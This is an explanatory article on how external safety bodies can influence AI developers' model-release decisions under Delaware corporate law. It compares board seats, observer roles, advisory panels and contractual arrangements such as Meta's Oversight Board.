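# How external safety bodies can influence AI developers without the fiduciary duties of directors

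## Who decides in an AI company, and what an adviser lacks

An external safety body reviews or advises on the safety of an AI developer's decisions from outside the developer's board and staff. Some of these bodies are panels of a few experts who meet occasionally, while others send staff to test unreleased models on the developer's own systems. The developer's directors have the power to decide for the company and owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for its benefit. Advisers, the members of external safety bodies, normally have neither this power nor these duties.

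How much an external safety body can achieve therefore depends partly on company law. For OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, that is Delaware law. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco but are incorporated in Delaware, and in the United States the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs how its stockholders, directors and officers deal with one another.

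### Stockholders, board and chief executive

Stockholders supply a company's capital and hold its shares. They elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breaking their duties, as Anthropic explained when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors. The directors form the board, which chooses and oversees the chief executive. The chief executive and the rest of the leadership hire and manage the staff.

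The board of a Delaware corporation, rather than its stockholders, has authority over how the business is run. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, provides for the company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls this a cardinal precept of Delaware law and cites the 1984 decision *Aronson v. Lewis*. The words "under the direction of" let the board delegate. A board of part-time members cannot approve every product change, so it leaves most decisions to the chief executive and other officers. The board can still limit their authority, take a decision back or appoint someone else.

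Under an exception in Section 141(a), a company's certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter, may give some of the board's powers to other people. Unless the charter does so, even an expert outsider has no legal role in managing the company.

### One release, from recommendation to launch

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the company had announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of two danger levels in its safety policy. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections that accompanied the launch but does not name anyone who approved it. The public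 source on how such a decision should be made is the policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI staff first test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient and propose better ones.

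The group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive or a designate, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to filibuster. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

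The board thus has legal authority over the launch, but has let the chief executive exercise it. The people who know most about the model's dangers can only make recommendations. Outside experts are one step further from the decision, because the Safety Advisory Group chooses whether to ask for an independent opinion and then uses it as part of the evidence for its own non-binding advice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the company restructured. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a new corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the committee explicit authority to halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own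 safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out that the framework reflects none of these changes. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

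There is less public information about who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under Section 141(a), the default is that management decides for as long as the board allows it to.

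### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* is the state's own guide to these duties.

The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. They must gather the information material to a decision, critically review what management gives them, and take enough time to decide. Courts ask whether directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. Many charters contain an exculpation clause, which removes directors' liability for damages when they breach this duty.

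The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and forbids them to put their own interests first. For example, a director may not profit from confidential company information or cause the company to break the law because doing so is profitable. The duty also requires directors to make good-faith efforts to have compliance policies and monitor whether senior managers follow them. A bad-faith failure to monitor can lead to oversight liability.

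Courts apply both duties through the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they acted with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. If most of the board has a conflict, the directors may lose this protection, and they generally have to show that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the corporation.

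Suppose an adviser warns the board that a model could help its users attack hospital networks. The warning is plainly material, so the directors should read and test it, but they do not have to agree with it. If they study it, question the staff and release the model anyway, the business judgment rule will normally protect them.

Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on an expert's opinion, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence. A reassuring report is therefore legally useful to a board that wants to launch, but a critical one does not oblige the board to stop. Members of an external safety body have reason to consider this before signing a favourable opinion on a narrow question.

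### How a public benefit corporation changes the task

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may serve other interests only as a means to that end. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, draw this rule from a line of court decisions. An adviser who cites harm to the public would therefore have to show that the harm will eventually cost stockholders money.

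OpenAI's commercial business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Section 362 in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines this form as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit that it intends to produce. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit, but it sets no order of priority among them.

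Delaware's public benefit corporation law lets directors delay a profitable model for the public's sake, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people who would benefit from the company's public purpose or who are affected by its conduct. They meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An external safety body that owns no stock cannot bring such a suit.

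Delaware's first written decision on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved the deal, relying on the rule that directors who sell control of a company must get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public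 Benefit Corporations*). He dismissed the claims under section 365(b), because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had attacked only its search for a better price.

Greco and Guarnera read section 365(b) as working like a statutory business judgment rule. On that reading, an informed, disinterested board has about the same legal protection whether it puts revenue ahead of caution or caution ahead of revenue. However, the case was about a financing, and no court has yet applied the section to a disputed model release.

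A stricter rule requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed it as a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain regards this rule as the most important concession the two officials won, but notes that OpenAI has never publicly said which decisions it covers.

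Anthropic wrote that the public benefit structure permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

### What comes with a director's seat

Directors have certain rights by law, even if the chief executive dislikes how they use them. An adviser starts with none of these rights and has to negotiate for each.

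| | Director | Adviser without a special agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | One vote at board meetings, unless the charter provides for more or less | No vote |
| Information | A right to inspect company records for purposes related to the role | Whatever the developer chooses to share |
| Removal | By the stockholders entitled to vote on the seat | By the developer, whenever it likes |
| Duties | Care and loyalty, owed to the corporation and its stockholders | Normally no fiduciary duty |

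Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives directors the right to records, and section 141(k) governs their removal. Stockholders can normally remove a director, with or without cause, by a majority of the shares entitled to vote. If the charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class's vote counts for removing that director without cause. A chief executive cannot, in that role, dismiss a director for asking difficult questions.

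Advisers have no comparable protection. In 2019 Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council about a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Although the dispute was not about any advice the council had given, its members had no legal means of keeping it open.

Under section 141, a board can delegate its powers to a committee, but only directors can be members, so an outside safety expert would have to become a director to join a committee with power over releases. The section also requires every director to be a natural person. An organisation that wants a seat must therefore find an individual to fill it, and that individual owes the duties of a director to the company.

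### Four outside roles

People often use "advisory board" for arrangements with very different powers. Four roles are worth keeping apart.

An advisory panel can only give opinions. In a short Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to create such a panel, the Frontier Risk Council. Its members would be experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with the company's teams.

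A contracted decision-maker issues decisions that the company has promised to carry out. For example, Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to follow those rulings. The board's authority comes from that agreement and is limited to its terms.

An evaluator tests models or examines a developer's safety work and reports what it finds. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships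 over time. Evaluators may learn a great deal about a model, but this depends on the access the developer grants, and a bad result does not by itself stop a launch.

A holder of appointment rights chooses some or all of a company's directors and leaves the decisions to them. Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Appointment rights do not in themselves give the holder a say over a particular model, only influence over the directors who decide about it. The Foundation can also halt a release, but that power comes from the separate authority of its Safety and Security Committee.

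One organisation can fill several of these roles at once, so its founding documents and contracts are a better guide to its power than its title.

### What counts as influence

An external safety body has influence if it can change a decision that the developer would otherwise have made. If a developer consults a panel at length and adopts nine of its ten recommendations, but staff had already planned all nine, the panel has had no influence by this definition, though its work may have been useful in other ways.

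A cautious decision does not prove that an outsider influenced it. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which cites CNBC. The article does not attribute the decision to an outside body. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave better evidence of outside influence in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, adds that when and why this happened remains unknown. The committee is also an unusual case, since most members of its parent board sit on the commercial company's board.

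A safety body's influence is hard to measure from outside, because a developer that expects an objection may change its plans before anyone raises it. The most useful record shows what the developer intended before the body spoke and what it did afterwards.

A body can also have legal authority without enough influence to make its decisions last. OpenAI's board clearly had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed for a reversal. Four days later, Altman was set to return and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. An independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Even so, a body with no vote should expect at least as much resistance when it tries to stop something that staff and investors want.

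Such a body can draw influence from five sources:

- a contract, in which the developer promises to carry out the body's decisions or to answer its recommendations;
- the power to choose directors, who then cast the votes that advisers lack;
- rights of access and publication, which let the body find out what is happening and tell others;
- formal warnings to the board, which put a danger before people who have a legal duty to inform themselves;
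- public enforcement, where an attorney general or regulator can hold the developer to its commitments.

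## Choosing between a board seat and an outside role

A developer that wants independent safety expertise can offer an expert a board seat or an outside role. This choice comes before negotiating terms, because the law sets most of a director's terms but almost none of an adviser's.

Black, Cheffins and Klausner noted in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that fear of being sued has long been a leading reason candidates turn down board seats, but they found that directors almost never lose their own money in such suits. For a safety expert, it matters more whose interests the role must serve and what it lets the expert do and say.

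### What changes with a seat

A single director's vote rarely decides the outcome. On a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, a safety expert who cannot persuade any colleagues loses six to one. An adviser whose contract makes their decisions binding may have more power than any single director over a narrow question, such as whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

A seat also brings a lot of work that has little to do with safety. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed a board's main tasks, including choosing senior officers, controlling executives' pay, setting high-level policy and deciding how to raise and spend capital. A director owes the duty of care on all of these, while an adviser can spend the same hours on a model's test results. But a director has a legal right to see company records, and an adviser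 has to negotiate for access.

An adviser can treat safety as the only consideration, while the law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance safety against stockholders' returns. The difference is smaller at OpenAI, whose directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, though they still have to weigh stockholders' returns in most other votes.

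Directors depend on stockholders for their seats. At OpenAI Group, the company's commercial arm, either the OpenAI Foundation or a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that investors could use this power against directors who seem too focused on the mission. An adviser has no job security by default, but one who negotiates a fixed term and narrow grounds for dismissal could be harder to remove than a director.

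An expert who joins a board can still speak openly about the industry. When the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

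That statement relied on public evidence and his own judgement. A director who learned from board papers that a safeguard had failed would risk breaching the duty of loyalty by publishing it. An adviser's freedom to publish depends on the contract, which may be stricter or looser than a director's duty. An expert who signs no confidentiality agreement is free to publish, but will usually know much less.

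### How directors avoid paying damages

Stockholders can sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty, a claim that advisers do not normally face. Delaware law gives directors several ways to avoid paying for such claims themselves.

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* against directors who had sold their company, Trans Union, without adequately informing themselves. The state passed section 102(b)(7) the next year in response to a crisis in the market for directors' insurance, as Mitchell explains in *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hold*. The section, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, lets a company include an exculpation clause in its charter.

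An exculpation clause can free directors from paying damages to the corporation or its stockholders for breach of fiduciary duty. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits, so in practice it protects directors who were careless. Because the clause covers only damages, a court can still order directors to do something or to stop.

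The clause protects officers less than directors, because it cannot shield officers from claims brought by the company or by stockholders on its behalf. A chief executive who carelessly approves a dangerous release may therefore be more exposed to liability than non-management directors who carelessly allow it.

Directors of public benefit corporations have additional protection. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests has not, for that reason alone, acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under this default, stockholders cannot overcome the exculpation clause simply by showing that the board gave safety too little weight.

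Indemnification is a company's promise to pay the legal costs and losses of someone sued over their role. What the company can pay depends on who is suing. Section 145 of the Delaware Code lets a company pay a director's legal costs, settlement and damages in a suit by outsiders, or by stockholders over their own losses. The director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed their conduct was not against the company's interests.

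In a derivative suit, stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In such a suit, the company can pay the director's legal costs but not the damages, since it would be paying itself. If a director wins either kind of suit, the company must reimburse the director's legal costs. It doesn't have to reimburse an adviser who wins unless it has promised to.

Insurance can cover much of the remaining liability. Section 145(g) lets a company insure its directors even against liabilities it could not legally indemnify, including damages in a derivative suit.

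### A stockholder suit over a harmful release

The adviser in the earlier example warns that a model could help its users attack hospital networks. Suppose the board of a public benefit corporation releases the model anyway, criminals use it to shut down several hospitals, and the company pays $500 million in compensation. Stockholders with 3% of the shares then bring a derivative suit to recover that sum from the directors.

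If the directors read the warning, questioned the staff and had no conflict of interest, the suit will probably end early, because section 365(b) normally protects an informed and disinterested decision, as it did in *Drakes Landing*. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes and papers how they considered each of the interests they must balance. Those records would be central to the directors' defence.

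OpenAI's directors might find this defence harder to use. Section 365(b) covers decisions that involve balancing interests, whereas OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. If the board released a dangerous model for the revenue, stockholders could argue that the directors had broken the charter and lost the protection.

If most of the directors never opened the adviser's report, their decision was not informed, so section 365(b) does not protect them and a court might find them grossly negligent. They still pay no damages if the charter has an exculpation clause.

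To get past that clause, the stockholders could try to prove bad faith, for example by showing that the directors knew for months that nobody was monitoring misuse of the company's models and deliberately did nothing. The company could pay the directors' legal fees during the case, provided they promised to repay the money if they turned out not to qualify for it. It could not pay the damages, and if the directors lost, it could cover their legal costs only with a court's approval.

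At that point the directors would depend on insurance. Suppose the company has $200 million of cover and the two sides settle for $120 million. If the policy applies, the insurers pay all of it. The directors might have to use their own money if the insurers could refuse to pay, for example because the company had lied in its application, or if a court awarded the full $500 million. The stockholders would also have reason to avoid a trial, since most directors could not pay the $300 million above the insurance limit, and a finding of deliberate wrongdoing might let the insurers refuse to pay anything.

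### How often directors have paid

Black and colleagues searched court decisions, regulators' notices and the press for payments by outside directors of public companies between 1980 and 2005. Because public records rarely show who paid a settlement, they also interviewed senior lawyers at 24 firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight large insurers and seven insurance brokers. They counted legal fees as well as damages, but left out insider trading cases.

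Researchers found 13 cases in which outside directors had paid with their own money. Ten concerned failures of oversight, two concerned disloyalty, and one concerned directors' pay that allegedly exceeded the board's powers. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

Only one of the 13 payments, in *Van Gorkom*, followed a trial. The $23.5 million settlement exceeded the directors' $10 million of insurance. According to the public account, the family behind the company that bought Trans Union paid the difference and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity.

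The largest payments by outside directors for failures of oversight followed two corporate frauds. Twelve outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid $24.75 million between them in 2005, and ten at the energy company Enron paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a separate case over employees' pensions. In both cases the lead plaintiff insisted on personal payments. Some other cases involved much smaller companies with little or no insurance. Two directors of Ramtek, an uninsured computer graphics company, paid $300,000 between them plus their legal fees.

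Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured outside director who has not been dishonest faces a serious risk only when four conditions hold together: the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, investors have a large claim under section 11 of the Securities Act or an unusually strong fraud claim, and the people most to blame have enough money to be worth pursuing. Section 11 covers false statements in the document that registers shares for sale. A director can also run up legal bills in a weak case if the company is insolvent and has too little insurance to pay for a defence.

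The count stops in 2005, so it cannot show how often directors have paid since then. But Delaware still has the exculpation, indemnification and insurance rules that partly explained the low numbers. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter article that draws on the same research, found that the risk is also very low in other countries, because companies and insurers usually pay there too.

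Section 11 will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic has already issued a prospectus. In July 2026 OpenAI, which was considering a stock market debut in 2027, appointed the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). A director of a newly listed developer would face Section 11 claims, which Delaware's exculpation clauses do not cover because those clauses apply only to fiduciary duty.

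An expert who stays off the board avoids a small risk of financial loss. A lawsuit is more likely to take up a director's time, cause stress and damage their reputation, and staying off the board reduces those risks too. A candidate for a board seat should still ask to see the exculpation clause, the indemnification agreement and the insurance policy, and check whether the insurance would cover directors even if the company became insolvent or its managers committed misconduct.

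### The board observer

A board observer can attend board meetings and receive the papers but cannot vote. Lenders and others sometimes obtain this right through a loan agreement or other contract, as the law firm Kramer Levin explains in *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act*. An external safety body could ask for the same right, so that its observer would hear about a planned release before the decision and could raise objections with the directors in person.

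The court in *Obasi* considered whether investors could sue observers as if they were directors. Tibet Pharmaceuticals controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines and sold shares to the public in the United States. Its registration statement did not mention that the Chinese business had defaulted on a loan and had to repay it within 60 days. After the offering, the lender auctioned the business's assets and the share price collapsed.

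Investors sued Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, among others, under section 11. The registration statement named both men as non-voting observers who "may nevertheless significantly influence the outcome" of board decisions. Section 11 applies to people named in a registration statement, with their consent, as directors or as "performing similar functions". Investors suing under it do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

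A lower court thought a jury should decide whether the influence of the observers, Zou and Downs, made them similar to directors. The Third Circuit reversed, two to one. Zou and Downs could not vote, they were loyal to the investment bank that had chosen them, and stockholders could not remove them. The majority compared them to a respected research analyst, who may influence a board but has no power over it. Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that Congress had required a person's functions to be similar to a director's, not identical.

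The decision is reassuring for advisers as well as observers, because the majority cited a 1968 case in which a member of an "executive advisory board" also fell outside section 11. The judge there thought the law was probably aimed at people who run a company but avoid the title of director to escape liability.

But the judges looked only at the powers described in the registration statement, and said that the title of observer would not protect someone if the document gave them powers like a director's. They also listed other laws that let investors sue people who commit fraud. A federal court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would not have to follow the decision. Kramer Levin notes that the law on observers' liability remains generally undeveloped.

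### OpenAI's two observers

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are directors of the OpenAI Foundation and non-voting observers on the board of OpenAI Group. Both sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as an observer at OpenAI Group.

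Kolter's observer seat comes from OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the committee's chair to be a director of the Foundation and not of OpenAI Group. The chair may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano announced his appointment about seven weeks before that deadline.

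Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation and owe duties to it, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. They are observers at OpenAI Group, where they have no vote and would not normally owe stockholders a fiduciary duty. If OpenAI Group's directors discuss how much revenue a delay would cost, neither observer has a duty to protect that revenue for stockholders.

Most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The agreement with California requires anyone on both boards to attend annual training on the separate duties. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. An observer seat avoids much of this difficulty because the observer receives the information without taking on a second set of duties.

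Kolter and Christiano have much more power than the observers in *Obasi* because they can use what they hear at OpenAI Group in their work on a committee that can stop its releases. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, its registration statement will probably describe that committee. *Obasi* does not settle whether power held through a parent nonprofit would make an observer similar to a director.

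Christiano's appointment at OpenAI also limits his work for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He advises the center but will now stay out of its model evaluations and anything there that concerns OpenAI. An organisation that places one of its experts on a developer's board may have to give up that person's work on other developers.

### Whether power without duty is unaccountable

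Directors can make decisions that cost stockholders billions of dollars, but they owe duties of care and loyalty, and stockholders can sue them or vote them out. An external safety body that could block a release might have as much power over that decision as the directors, without owing anyone a fiduciary duty. It might delay a useful model because its members were too cautious, disliked the company or had ties to a competitor.

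Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, an outsider who receives some of the board's powers through the charter also takes on the corresponding duties. Section 102(b)(7) allows the charter to exculpate that person in the same way as a director. A developer that uses its charter to give an external safety body some of the board's powers should therefore expect that body to take on fiduciary duties.

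Defenders of an outside role can answer that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to people whom a model's users might harm, such as a hospital patient. If advisers owed the same duties, they would have to weigh the developer's revenue too, and the developer would lose the independent judgement it had asked for. Without those duties, an adviser can openly serve safety alone and leave the directors to consider everything else.

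Directors rarely pay out of their own pockets, so personal liability is not the main thing that keeps them careful. In *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis*, Black and colleagues argued that such rare liability is justifiable where reputation and other non-legal pressures give directors enough reason to be vigilant. The same argument can apply to advisers, but only if other people can see what they did, because an adviser whose opinions stay secret has little reputation at stake.

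If an outside body can only make recommendations, its lack of fiduciary duties matters less, because the directors still make the decision and answer for it. If its decisions bind the developer, that lack is a serious concern, and the body should accept other checks instead. It could publish its reasons, disclose its members' financial interests and let an independent person remove a member for misconduct.

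Members of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. They do owe fiduciary duties, but to a charitable mission, and attorneys general can enforce those duties. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI Group. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this interest could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

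An expert's choice depends heavily on what the developer will put in writing. A purely advisory role with no guaranteed access or term is usually weaker than a board seat, which at least brings a vote and a right to records. An outside role is the better choice when the developer agrees to be bound by the outside body's decisions, or grants access and publication rights that it cannot easily withdraw.

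## Binding the company by contract

A developer can promise in a contract to carry out an outside body's decisions on particular questions, and the body can sue if the developer breaks that promise. An outsider cannot enforce a public pledge. On 29 September 2026, for example, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House, under which each company should have an independent auditor or evaluator check its safety controls. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding and imposes no penalties.

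A binding promise works best on a narrow question. A court could enforce a promise to "act safely" far less easily than a promise not to release any model above a stated level of hacking ability until the body has confirmed in writing that the safeguards meet an agreed standard. The contract would also have to settle who measures that ability, how long the body has to answer, and what happens if it misses the deadline.

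A contract also requires a party that can sign it with the developer. A committee of the developer's own staff cannot realistically hold the developer to a contract. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) explain in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a separate legal entity, nonprofit or for-profit, can agree with the developer that the entity's decisions will bind the developer. They knew of only one ethics board with that power in practice, Meta's Oversight Board.

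### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 and pays for it through a purpose trust, which is run to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people. The trust funds a limited liability company, which signs contracts with the Board's members. Meta chooses the trustees, who manage the limited liability company and formally appoint the members.

The members therefore work under contracts with the limited liability company, and Meta has no employment contract with them that it could end after an unwelcome ruling. They serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew twice. A committee of members proposes new colleagues and recommends whether to keep or remove existing ones. The separation from Meta is incomplete because Meta picks the trustees and provides the funding.

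Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but it has committed only to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations on wider policy. For example, the Board might rule that Meta wrongly removed a photograph from a breast cancer campaign, and also recommend that Meta tell users whenever software has removed their posts. Meta would have to restore the photograph, but it could reject the recommendation as long as it responded publicly.

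Meta's compliance with rulings to restore photographs is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a ruling against a release. Restoring one photograph costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a new model by three months could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What the adoption rate leaves out

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's figures confirm the number of recommendations. The company had responded to 326 by December 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

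The 75% figure is hard to interpret because it combines full and partial adoption and counts a small change to a help page the same as a new rule for billions of users. It may include changes that Meta was already planning. The Board could also raise the figure by recommending only what Meta was likely to accept. The number of recommendations that Meta first opposed and later carried out would be more useful.

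The rate also excludes decisions that Meta never put to the Board. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States, relax its hate speech rules and stop most proactive moderation. These changes affected far more posts than the Board could ever review, and its power over individual posts did not let it veto the changes. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, written five years after the Board took its first cases, found few people satisfied with the result.

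### Money in an irrevocable trust

The Board's trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish the members for a ruling by taking back money it has already paid in. Irrevocability does not protect them if Meta stops making new payments.

In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years to its Oversight Board, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). By April 2026 it had cut the Board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relied on unnamed sources, also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. A source told Engadget that Meta had paid only half of the money due for 2028 (*Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*).

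In May, Meta agreed to give its Oversight Board more money. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the payment would secure the Board's operations through 2028. TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) cites Platformer for the $13 million figure and adds that Meta may still end its support afterwards.

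A safety body should ask for all its funding up front. If it needs $10 million a year for five years and the developer pays annually, the developer still controls $30 million at the end of the second year, when the body may be considering its first difficult veto. If the developer instead pays all $50 million into an irrevocable trust at the start, it loses that leverage until the body wants a renewal. The contract should also require the developer to submit every model that meets the agreed test, because otherwise the developer could fund the body fully and send it no models to review.

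### What Board members propose for AI developers

Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their minimum terms are irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms for members, removal only for cause, global representation, and a defined remit that can adapt as the technology changes. Developers would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos also think these bodies should control their own membership.

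Another of their conditions is that the body should apply standards the company cannot change for its own convenience. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold comes from a policy that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. If a contract gave a safety body a veto over "Critical" models without fixing the threshold, OpenAI could shrink the veto by raising it. The parties could avoid this by attaching a dated copy of the policy to the contract and agreeing that later versions apply only with the body's consent.

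Suzanne Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objected that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, is about "vibes, not rights". Her colleagues Yoshino and Lemos add that it has no enforcement mechanism. A contract could supply one by letting an outside body rule on whether Anthropic had departed from the constitution.

All three are members of the Oversight Board, and Yoshino and Lemos concede that it is far from perfect and that content moderation differs from AI governance. For example, users can appeal about a post after it has appeared, while a safety body would have to judge complex technical evidence before a launch, probably within weeks. Developers may also refuse such an arrangement. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong outside board, because it would reduce their power.

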